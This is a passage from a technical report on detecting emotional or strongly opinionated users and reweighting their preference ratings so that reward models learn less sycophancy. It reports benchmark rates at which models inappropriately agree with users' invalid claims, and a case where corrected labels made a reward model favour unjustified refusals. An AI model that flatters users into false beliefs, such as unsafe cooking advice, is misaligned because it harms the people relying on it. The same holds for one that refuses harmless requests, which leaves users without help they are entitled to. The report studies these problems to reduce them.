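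The distress and strong-belief flags apply because the answer has to judge his mother's method. The self-assessment flag doesn't apply, because the remark about being a hopeless cook is only made in passing.

His claim that the method is safe is invalid, because raw kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys, and a slow cooker on low may not get hot enough. His account of what his mother used to do is unverifiable but grounded. His openness is low. The harm from wrongly agreeing is high, because it could make his whole family ill. The harm from wrongly objecting is low or medium, depending on how much the labeller thinks it would hurt him to hear his mother's recipe criticised.

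Small changes to the message show that these labels can move independently.

| Change to the message | Distress | Strong belief | Safety claim | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Invalid | Low |
| Lentils instead of kidney beans | Yes | Yes | Valid | Low |
| His mother is alive and well | No | Yes | Invalid | Low |
| "I think it's safe, but tell me if I'm wrong" | Yes | No | Invalid | High |

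A filter on distress or strong belief would flag both the kidney-bean and lentil versions or neither, because only the validity label distinguishes them. If the user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls his mother's method safe, the rating rewards a dangerous mistake in the kidney-bean version and a correct answer in the lentil version.

A developer could flag only emotional or opinionated conversations that also contain a doubtful claim. That would spare many good ratings, but it would require checking facts, and the context filter is convenient mainly because it doesn't.

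### Openness and self-belief in model tests

Some evidence suggests that models wrongly agree more often in conversations like these, though it's stronger for some traits than others and clearest for openness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, about a third of them for each level of openness. Each message contained a claim that was invalid, contested or unverifiable. The next table shows, for each model, the rates of inappropriate agreement mentioned earlier, from tests with no other context.

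| Model | Low openness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 14 models | 34.2% | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Most of the difference lies between low openness and the other two levels, so a filter probably doesn't need to separate medium from high.

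All four Claude models had their lowest rate at low openness. For three of them, the rates were below 1% at every level. Claude 4.6 Opus's rates correspond to roughly one, two and three answers out of about 1,100 messages per level. The difference was larger for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at about 16 answers against 45. But when a long earlier conversation with the same invented user preceded the message, all four Claude models had their highest rate at low openness, like most of the other models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate was then 5.7% at low openness and 1.6% at high openness.

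These results depend on how the user wrote the message, and the user's general character may be a poor substitute for that. The same team scored each invented person's description for how much that person wanted others to agree with them. When the model saw no profile, people who wanted agreement more received slightly less inappropriate agreement. The odds were about 7% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. The team did this analysis after the fact, but it gives developers little reason to flag users by stored personality profiles.

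The evidence is weaker for self-assessment. The mean rate of inappropriate agreement was 29.8% for messages about users' beliefs about themselves and 16.6% for factual messages. However, the test set didn't balance validity across these topics, and a false fact may be easier for a model to detect than an inflated self-image.

### Confidence and quoted opinions

The evidence on how strongly held beliefs affect sycophancy comes mostly from factual questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,600 questions to 14 models, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion attached in one of 21 phrasings. The user's stated confidence was among the three most influential factors, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive phrasing. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which sycophancy was also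 higher when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and highest when they expressed conviction.

That supports labelling the strength of a belief, not just its presence. But in Seo and colleagues' tests, how confidently the opinion was worded made less difference when the opinion was wrong, which is when agreement does harm.

The prompt "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was a wrong answer, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have taken this as a scenario to continue. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field caused the next largest drop, 16 points.

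A quoted opinion can mislead a model even when the user has no attachment to it. It should still count as a near miss, because the filter is meant to catch ratings distorted by what the user wants to hear, and a student quoting a columnist may not mind which answer they get. Labellers can also ignore credentials, because claims of expertise made little difference in Seo and colleagues' tests or in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), where simply stating an opinion was the main influence.

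### Sadness and warm-trained models

The best evidence on distress comes from an experiment on warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions.

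They asked each question both on its own and with a short personal statement that expressed an emotion, a relationship to the model, or the stakes. They also asked every version with and without a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when the question was about the capital of France. This produced 18 conditions and 439,792 observations. The table shows how much higher the error rate was for the warm models than for the original models.

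| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from several analyses, so differences of about a point mean little. For comparison with the last row, Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 points for questions with neither a belief nor an emotion. Most of the rise from 6.8 to 12.1 seems to come from the wrong belief.

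Sadness had a clear effect, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. A single label for all strong emotions would therefore combine emotions that have different effects, so labellers should record which emotion they saw.

Warmth itself, rather than retraining in general, seems to be responsible. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same answers, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. But the table compares warm models with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how much a user's sadness affects an assistant that hasn't been trained to be warmer.

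Stakes had little effect in these studies. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, models agreed inappropriately with 22.3% of medium-stakes messages and 20.9% of high-stakes ones. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the wording of the stakes changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Stakes labels are therefore a poor guide to where bias occurs, but they can help a developer decide which flagged conversations an expert should review.

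### Models' answers and users' ratings

None of these experiments shows that ratings from sad, certain or self-judging users are unreliable. They measured what models wrote, while the filter acts on what people preferred. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate warm answers, without using ratings, and the models became more prone to error around sad users. They simulated a sad user by adding a sentence to a quiz question. They suggest that the problem could come from raters who reward warmth over correctness and from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, but they didn't test either explanation.

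If a model agrees too readily with closed-minded users, both of the answers it gives them to compare may agree with them. A rating of two such answers teaches the model little about whether to agree, so deleting it would do little to reduce the bias.

If models make more mistakes with these users, good ratings from them are more valuable. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' test messages, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. If a real user in that state preferred a gentle correction, a filter on distress would delete a rating that could correct the model.

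## Detecting them, and how often detectors err

A company with millions of rated conversations can't pay people to label them all, so software has to do most of the flagging. The company could use a word list, a small trained classifier, a large language model with a written rubric, or a probe on a model's internal activity, listed roughly in order of how much work they take to set up and run.

Recall is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. Emotion benchmarks usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

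F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages this score over all the emotions in the test, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

### Word lists and patterns

A word list flags messages that contain terms such as "heartbroken" or "hopeless", and a pattern can match phrases such as "only a fool could". Both take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a message.

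Word lists and patterns don't identify who is speaking or what the words are about. The pattern above would flag the student who quoted a columnist on rent control, and a list containing "died" would flag the lentil question. Sarcasm causes similar mistakes, as when someone writes "I'm heartbroken" about a discontinued font. These methods can also miss emotional messages such as "My husband moved out on Tuesday. Should I have seen it coming?", which contains no emotional word. Every language and dialect also needs its own entries, since a British user may be "gutted" where an American is "crushed".

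Some users avoid the obvious words on purpose. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's trained safety classifier did not flag the messages, and a word list would have missed them too.

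Word lists are more useful for finding candidates that a better detector or a person then checks. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, used keyword lists to find Reddit posts that might express distress, screened them with a language model, and then had people label them. They drew a fifth of their posts at random before any keyword search to check whether the search had skewed their results. A developer building a test set should also include a random sample, because a set found by keyword will contain few of the calmly worded messages that detectors are most likely to miss.

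### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how wording relates to each emotion. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a small language model such as BERT on the labelled text. The classifier scores each message for each emotion, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or no. Because it processes the whole message, it can learn that "I'm dead" is usually a joke.

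The standard English test is GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments. Three or five people labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and neutral. Scores on it vary widely with the task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reduced the labels to joy, sadness, anger and fear, and its best fine-tuned classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.78. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) used seven classes, including neutral, and trained simple classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Its best macro-F1 was 0.60, with precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.53.

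The lower score is probably the better guide for a filter. Piccolo and colleagues removed neutral comments, so their classifiers only had to identify which emotion a comment expressed, not whether it expressed any. A filter has to make that second judgment on every conversation, and most conversations are about unemotional subjects such as spreadsheets. Ciani and colleagues included neutral comments in their test, and their best classifier missed, on average, nearly half of the cases in each class.

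Classifiers also do much worse on text unlike their training data. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two emotion classifiers, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on social media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. These are their average macro-F1 scores on the eight test sets used for both.

| Training | tabularisai | XLM-EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.69 | 0.69 |
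| Fine-tuned on a different dataset | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Public version, no further training | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning XLM-EMO on a dataset that didn't match the test data made it slightly worse than not fine-tuning it at all. The best substitute for matching data was often data from the same collection in another language, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the language. Conversations with an assistant differ from tweets in length and purpose, so a developer will probably see a similar loss unless it trains the detector on its own labelled conversations.

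Even a classifier trained on real conversations can miss many cases, as a test of Ash's embedding-based safety classifier shows. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model search 10,000 random conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged 576, of which the classifier had already caught 300. Clinicians found 45 true cases among the other 276. Even if all 300 were genuine, the classifier caught only 87% of the true cases among the conversations the model flagged. In a second batch of 10,000, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 82%. Most of the study's authors work for Ash's maker.

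Emotion classifiers don't detect strong beliefs, because a person can be calm and certain at the same time. Stance classifiers, which label a text as for or against a proposition, don't detect them either. "I suspect the cycle lane hurt those shops" and "Only a fool could deny that it did" take the same side, but only the second is a strong belief as defined for the filter. The developer would need examples labelled for certainty, and others labelled for self-assessment.

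### Language models with a rubric

A large language model can apply a written definition without any training examples. The developer describes what counts as distress and which similar cases don't, then asks the model for a yes or no. The model can also use the earlier messages, so it may recognise that the student is quoting someone.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 such classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers run first, checking for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence on the assistant. If one of these flags a conversation, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, which check, for example, whether the user is seeking support or sharing a personal problem. This saves much computation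 because most conversations have little emotional content.

To avoid some errors, the instructions also tell the model to ignore the content of any story the user wants help writing and allow it to answer "unsure". The system skips conversations that aren't in English.

A developer could reuse only parts of this. Six of the 20 narrower classifiers judge the assistant's messages and two judge an exchange between user and assistant, but labels for a context filter should depend only on the user. None of the remaining 12 covers strong beliefs. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and found that the results correlated with users' survey answers. They warn that the output describes overall patterns and isn't precise about individual conversations, which a filter has to judge.

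Long conversations create a further problem. Phang and colleagues counted a whole conversation as positive if any message in it was positive. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 26% of conversations with 30 messages, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. They tested a correction that asks how likely a random draw of K messages would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation of N messages with m flagged, the score becomes

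1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. One flag in 20 messages, with K set to 5, gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1. But someone who mentions only once that she has been crying for an hour would get the same reduced score. For a filter, it would be better to ask one question about everything the user wrote before the rated answer.

### Overestimating distress

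The most direct test of how well language models detect distress suggests that many overestimate it. Aquilina and colleagues collected 9,587 judgements of 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including forums for mothers, fathers and veterans. People who shared the community's identity rated each post as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. On posts rated as showing no distress or mild distress, the open-weight models matched the human rating 31–44% of the time, and most of their errors were overestimates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative.

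Ordinary people from outside a community, who weren't told where the posts came from, didn't share the models' tendency to overestimate distress. They overestimated it in 18% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. Aquilina and colleagues caution that most of their posts came from a search for emotional language, which may have made the models more likely to overestimate. Giving the models information about the community reduced the overestimates but sometimes produced underestimates.

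These errors could also make a filter unfair. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which women expressed sadness and worry more openly than men, and veterans reported fewer symptoms than civilians despite greater trauma. A detector that relies on open expressions of sadness would remove more ratings from women than from equally distressed men or veterans. The assistant would then learn less about what women want from it.

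Models also struggle to infer what people feel from what they write. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) asked models to match the emotions people said they had felt, without giving them any examples, and none scored above 0.4 on either accuracy measure. The labels were fine-grained, which makes the task harder than spotting distress. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) raised prompted models' F1 scores by about 10 points by merging six emotions into three, although a fine-tuned classifier still did better with all six. A developer could likewise merge emotions it doesn't need to distinguish, while keeping sadness separate.

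Piccolo and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of language models on sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour, which used seven English datasets and one Chinese dataset. The strongest model had an average macro-F1 of 0.67. This result gives no reason to think the problem is solved, though it does not establish how models would handle a sarcastic user in a long conversation.

Language models do better at recognising what users think of an answer. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels of users' satisfaction and dissatisfaction with those of expert annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people. These figures apply only loosely to the filter, because a user who is angry with the assistant isn't necessarily distressed.

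### Rubrics or trained classifiers?

Across the ten datasets Piccolo and colleagues used, the best prompted systems had an average macro-F1 of about 0.71, and classifiers fine-tuned on the same kind of text averaged about 0.72. The differences on individual datasets were large. The prompted systems scored 0.13 to 0.16 higher on a set of German Reddit posts and 0.17 to 0.22 lower on GoEmotions. These tests left out texts with none of the four emotions. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognise that an emotion was absent, and its fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones for nearly every emotion.

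Cost may determine which detector a large company uses. GPT-6 Luna, a general language model, took a median of 1.1 seconds per text in Piccolo and colleagues' main test. OpenAI's decision service runs on the same model but returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. It was equally accurate and took 0.23 seconds. One sensible approach is to train a small classifier on several thousand conversations labeled by a language model and people, then send only the classifier's uncertain cases back to the language model.

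### Probes on internal activity

As a language model processes a conversation, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers. A simple probe is a logistic regression, like the one in Anthropic's audit of HH-RLHF, trained on labelled conversations to predict from these numbers whether the user is distressed. The probe is tiny, but the developer needs access to the numbers and has to run the model over every conversation.

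There is some reason to expect that models' internal representations contain the information needed to detect emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used GoEmotions to map how two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, represent emotions internally, and compared the maps with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotional words are. It doesn't give an error rate for detecting distress in conversations. The closest accuracy figures come from Ciani and colleagues, whose method is similar except that it uses a model's final summary of a text.

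A probe can also learn to detect sad topics instead of distress. If most of the distressed training examples mention funerals and break-ups, it may flag a florist's request for a funeral price list. The developer should include calm messages about sad topics, and distressed messages about dull ones, in both the training and the test data. Probes for an assistant's own tendencies, such as agreeing with users, are a separate tool.

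### Detectors that judge the answer as well

Some well-tested model judges assess the assistant's answer rather than the user's state, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how often detectors of that state err. The grader in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit labels the user's claims and then decides whether the answer agreed inappropriately. Three of the authors labelled 299 pairs of messages and answers, and the grader matched their majority label on 275. It flagged all 131 pairs that the majority labelled as inappropriate agreement (100% recall) and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168 (85.7% specificity).

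The authors discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels, so their judgements weren't fully independent. The grader did worse where people still disagreed, matching the majority on 93% of the items on which all three agreed and 79% of those that split two to one. It also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further items that it had not seen as examples.

Clinicians disagree about such judgements too. For *DistressBench* (2026), three licensed clinicians assessed assistants' answers to people in crisis, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.64. The majority vote of three language models had a kappa of 0.73 with the clinicians. The study doesn't treat the higher figure as evidence that the models were more expert, since a majority vote removes some of the noise in a single judge's decisions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), individual models caught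 between 77% and 85% of the conversations that clinicians thought had a high potential for harm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also audited the user messages on their own. Claude 4.5 Opus had written each test message from a brief that called for one kind of pressure on the assistant, such as an emotional appeal, flattery or hostility. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o Mini, then rated 210 of the messages without seeing the briefs. Of the 30 messages meant to apply emotional pressure, both judges found it present in 86.7%, clear in 43.3% and stronger than any other tactic in 23.3%.

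These percentages don't measure recall, because a message in which neither judge found clear pressure may not have contained any. For hostility, both judges found the intended pressure in only six of 30 messages, possibly because the writer had been too polite. The wording of a rubric matters, since a filter that required clear emotional pressure would have flagged half as many of these messages as one that accepted any sign of it. Across all tactics, the two judges agreed 78% of the time on whether a tactic was clear, with a kappa of 0.52.

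### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that performs well in a balanced test may produce mostly false alarms in real data if true cases are rare. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' validation set, 44% of items were true cases, and the grader's precision was 84.5%. Suppose a developer ran a distress detector with the same recall (100%) and false positive rate (14.3%) on 1,000 conversations, 50 of which were true cases. It would flag all 50, along with about 136 of the other 950. Only 50 of the 186 flagged conversations would be true cases, a precision of 27%.

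In general, if π is the share of true cases, precision is

recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The next table gives precision at two levels of specificity, assuming perfect recall. The higher level comes from Stamatis and colleagues, who had clinicians check 600 random Ash conversations without seeing the language model's decisions. The model had wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations that showed no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

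| True cases per 1,000 | Precision at 85.7% specificity | Precision at 99.2% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 55% |
| 50 | 27% | 86% |
| 100 | 44% | 93% |
| 200 | 64% | 97% |

When true cases are rare, improving specificity raises precision far more than improving recall does. Everyday requests may also be easier to classify than validation items, so a detector's specificity on a company's own data could be higher than 85.7%. But suicidal thoughts are a narrower and more serious category than distress, so a filter that has to recognise hurt feelings may not be able to reach 99.2%.

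### How common emotional conversations are

Published data give only a rough idea of which row of the table applies. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers rarely or almost never, for example in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often by voice as by text. A company whose ratings come mainly from typed conversations may therefore have few true cases, many of them from the same people.

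A narrow category can be rare even in a mental health app. Clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%) of the 600 random conversations in Stamatis and colleagues' study. Ordinary distress must be much more common in the app.

The preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited give another estimate, this time of how often users make claims about themselves. The reported percentages cover only examples in which the user made some claim. But the team started with at most 50,000 examples per dataset, so their counts imply that users made claims about themselves in at least 2.5% of Chatbot Arena examples, 4.8% of HH-RLHF examples and 8.1% of Community Alignment examples. Some of these were probably passing remarks that don't need a flag. A base rate of about 5% is therefore a reasonable starting point for self-assessment, though not a measurement of it.

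People also choose which answers to rate, and someone who is upset may be more or less likely to do so. A developer should therefore measure the share of true cases among its rated conversations rather than among all conversations.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors can be made stricter or more lenient by changing their threshold, and the usual 0.5 may be a bad choice. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.31 on GoEmotions at that threshold and 0.45 with a separate threshold for each emotion. On a second dataset, which it had not trained on, the same change raised the score from 0.14 to 0.54, so the classifier had evidently learned more than its scores at 0.5 suggested.

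The best F1 score isn't necessarily the best setting for a filter, because F1 takes no account of what each kind of error costs. Let F be the cost of flagging an ordinary conversation and M the cost of missing a true case. If the probability of a true case is p, flagging has an expected cost of F × (1 − p), and not flagging has an expected cost of M × p. The developer should flag the conversation when

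p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 0.25 if a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.75 if the reverse is true.

This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, so that about a quarter of the conversations with a score of 0.25 are true cases. Developers can check this against labelled examples and rescale the scores if necessary. If a model answers only yes or no, they can run it several times on each conversation and count the yes answers. Stamatis and colleagues ran theirs four times on each conversation. In their first batch, 576 conversations got at least one yes, but only 258 got three or more.

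Their final setting, three out of four, still deliberately favoured recall over precision. That makes sense for a suicide monitor, since a clinician checks what it flags and a missed case could lead to a death. But when a rating filter misses a distressed user's rating, it does no harm if the user preferred the better answer. The filter should therefore have a higher threshold than a crisis detector, unless a developer's own audit shows that ratings from flagged users are much less reliable than others.

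### Estimating what the detector missed

Checking flagged conversations gives the detector's precision but not its recall, because the cases it missed are all among the conversations it didn't flag. To estimate recall, the developer also has to label a random sample of those.

Suppose a detector flags 6,000 of 100,000 rated conversations. Labellers check 300 of the flagged ones and find that 60% are true cases, which implies about 3,600 true cases among all those flagged. They then check 1,000 of the 94,000 unflagged conversations and find 10 true cases, or 1%, which implies about 940 misses. The estimated recall is 3,600 / (3,600 + 940), or 79%. Because the miss estimate is based on only 10 cases, its 95% range runs from about 450 to 1,730, so the recall could be from 68% to 89%, even if the precision estimate is exactly right.

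Finding no missed cases doesn't prove that there are none. If a random sample of n conversations contains no true cases, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/n, because if the share were 3/n, a sample that size would contain no true cases only about 5% of the time. If a random sample of 600 unflagged conversations contains no true cases, up to 0.5% of the 94,000 unflagged conversations, or 470, could still be true cases. By the same rule, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which missed none of 131 true cases, could still have a miss rate of up to 2.3%. Stamatis and colleagues' model caught all six true cases in the random sample, but with so few cases its real recall could be as low as 54%.

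Labellers can find more misses for the same effort by checking a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 4,000 of the 94,000 are in this group. Labellers check 400 of them and find 40 true cases, then check 600 of the other 90,000 and find three. Each group has to be scaled up separately, which gives 400 misses in the small group and 450 in the large one, or 850 in total. Pooling the samples would suggest a miss rate of 4.3% and about 4,000 misses, nearly five times as many. Checking low-scoring conversations is essential even though it finds few misses, because a conversation may score close to zero when the user writes in code or describes a disaster in one flat sentence.

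The labellers should not see the detector's score, and two of them should label each conversation independently before they discuss it. Sampling no more than one conversation per user also helps, because a few people account for much of the emotional use and could otherwise dominate the sample. The developer should estimate recall separately for each language and for groups that express distress differently, with enough true cases in each to make the estimate useful.

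## Removing, down-weighting or rebalancing flagged ratings

After a detector flags conversations, the developer must decide how much their ratings should count. The developer can delete the ratings, reduce their influence, rebalance the whole dataset by type of claim and user, or correct individual ratings that look wrong. The first three options all amount to choosing a weight for each rating.

### The weighted loss

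Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The standard loss, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives from the Bradley–Terry formula, is small when preferred answers score well above rejected ones. With a weight wᵢ for each pair i, it becomes

L = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(preferredᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts a lead in score into a probability. The same weights work in DPO, with its implicit reward in place of r.

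The weight w multiplies a pair's push on the scores. That push is 0.5w when the two answers score equally, and 0.1w when the preferred answer is already 2.2 points ahead. Removal sets w to 0, and down-weighting sets it between 0 and 1. Rebalancing gives different groups of ratings different weights, and some may be above 1.

Developers already weight preference pairs when training reward models, though for another purpose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, and weighted the pairs 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. They describe a higher weight as equivalent to showing the model the same pair more often. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, accuracy rose from 91.5% with the unweighted loss to 92.7% with the weighted one. Using the ratings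 instead to set the margin by which the preferred answer's score had to be higher left accuracy at 91.5%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same weighted loss.

These weights came from paid annotators' judgements of quality, so the result doesn't show that giving less weight to upset users' ratings would help. But this loss could be risky if a company asked its users how strongly they preferred an answer. An upset user might well call the flattering answer "much better", and the loss would triple the influence of that rating.

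### Removal or a lower weight

Removing a pair makes most sense when it would be useless whichever answer was marked as better. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The most successful method checked each rating against six public reward models and counted it as unreliable if more than half of them disagreed with it. Yeh and Li then either deleted the unreliable pairs or swapped their labels, trained Llama 3 8B on the result with DPO, and averaged the scores that a separate reward model gave its answers.

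| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs deleted | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deletion beat swapping on every dataset, but not always when bad pairs were identified in other ways. On HH-RLHF, for example, swapping scored 6.84 and deletion 6.28 when a pair counted as bad only if all six models disagreed with the rating.

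To find out why swapping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to such prompts were generic or made up, and swapping the label couldn't improve them. Some of the other marked pairs had been labeled correctly.

Yeh and Li estimate that deleting 20% to 30% of ratings works best, but their results vary a lot. On UltraFeedback, one deletion method lowered the average score at every share they tried, from 10% to 40%. Their estimate is also a poor guide for filtering by context, because they deleted ratings that looked wrong regardless of the user's state.

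They also did not measure agreement bias. If the six voting models and the model that scored the answers had all learned to favour agreement, the cleaning could have deleted ratings that preferred a sound correction over agreement and still appeared to succeed.

Down-weighting suits a developer who isn't sure that the flagged ratings are bad. With a weight of 0.5, the rating from the man who was furious about his bus timetable would keep half its influence, and the reward model could still learn something from it about clarity and tact. If the detector gives calibrated probabilities, the weight can be one minus the probability, so a conversation with a 30% chance of being a true case gets a weight of 0.7. However, bad ratings also keep part of their influence.

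A developer could also cap the total weight of each user's ratings. Since a few people account for much of the emotional use of assistants, a cap would limit their influence without anyone having to judge their mood. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in real ChatGPT conversations and found that, with the amount of data held fixed, drawing it from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

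### Rebalancing by validity and openness

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a more selective approach, which they did not test. They suggest that developers audit preference data by claim validity, user openness and subject, then reweight it so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. They also suggest collecting ratings from more representative raters.

A developer could rebalance the data by reducing the weight of ratings from closed users with invalid claims and increasing the weight of ratings from open users with equally invalid claims. In Chatbot Arena, the open users slightly preferred the answer that challenged them more, so their ratings can help teach a model to correct users in a way that deleting ratings alone can't.

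Another way is to rebalance the ratings within a group. Suppose 100 pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer, come from closed users with invalid claims, and the users chose the agreeing answer 60 times. Giving those 60 ratings a weight of 2/3 makes their total weight equal to that of the other 40, so the group no longer favours agreement. Giving all 100 ratings a weight of 1/2 would leave the ratio at 60 to 40.

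An even balance is too lenient if the evidence clearly refutes the claim, because the correcting answer should win most of the time. It may be about right for a contested claim.

The main advantage of rebalancing over removal is that it can leave the bus timetable rating at full weight, because the man's claim is valid. It takes more work, since someone has to label validity, and weighting inside a group also requires a grader for the answers. Large weights on small groups also make training noisier. If 50 rare pairs get a weight of 10 and another 1,000 keep a weight of 1, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 375, so the 1,050 pairs would be about as noisy as 375 equally weighted ones.

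### When to correct a rating

Relabelling means marking the rejected answer as preferred, or turning a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down. It works badly when applied to a whole flagged group. If users chose the worse answer in 30 of 100 flagged pairs, swapping every label corrects those 30 and makes the other 70 wrong. Swapping them all helps only if more than half the labels were wrong to begin with, and a flag for distress or strong belief is far too weak as evidence of that.

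Removing those 100 pairs would discard 70 good ratings along with the 30 bad ones. The case for doing so depends on the bad ratings all erring in the same direction, because mistakes that always favour agreement add up over many pairs, while random mistakes tend to cancel out.

Relabelling a pair is better than deleting it when someone can establish which answer is better without relying on the user's opinion. The man who slow-cooks raw kidney beans might choose an answer that calls his mother's method safe over one that tells him to boil them first. A checker can confirm that the second answer is right, and the corrected pair then teaches the reward model to prefer it. If both answers call the method safe, the developer should delete the pair. Careful people could disagree about which answer is better for the woman who wants to cut off her sister, so lowering that pair's weight is safer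 than relabelling it.

Peng and colleagues show how much correcting a few labels can affect a reward model. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request, and a naive pipeline would label the refusal a bad answer. They used a language model to find such complaints and corrected about 572 labels in a final dataset of about 186,000. The next table gives the accuracy of their smaller reward model on two kinds of test item.

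| Test item | Without the corrections | With the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, where the refusal should win | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Harmless request, where the helpful answer should win | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The corrections made the reward model much better at recognising justified refusals, but also made it favour unjustified ones. Correcting ratings on agreement could similarly teach a reward model to favour contradiction in general. A developer who relabels the kidney bean pair should therefore also train on pairs like the lentil version, where the user is right and the answer that agrees with him deserves the higher rating.

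### How biased ratings make a model more agreeable

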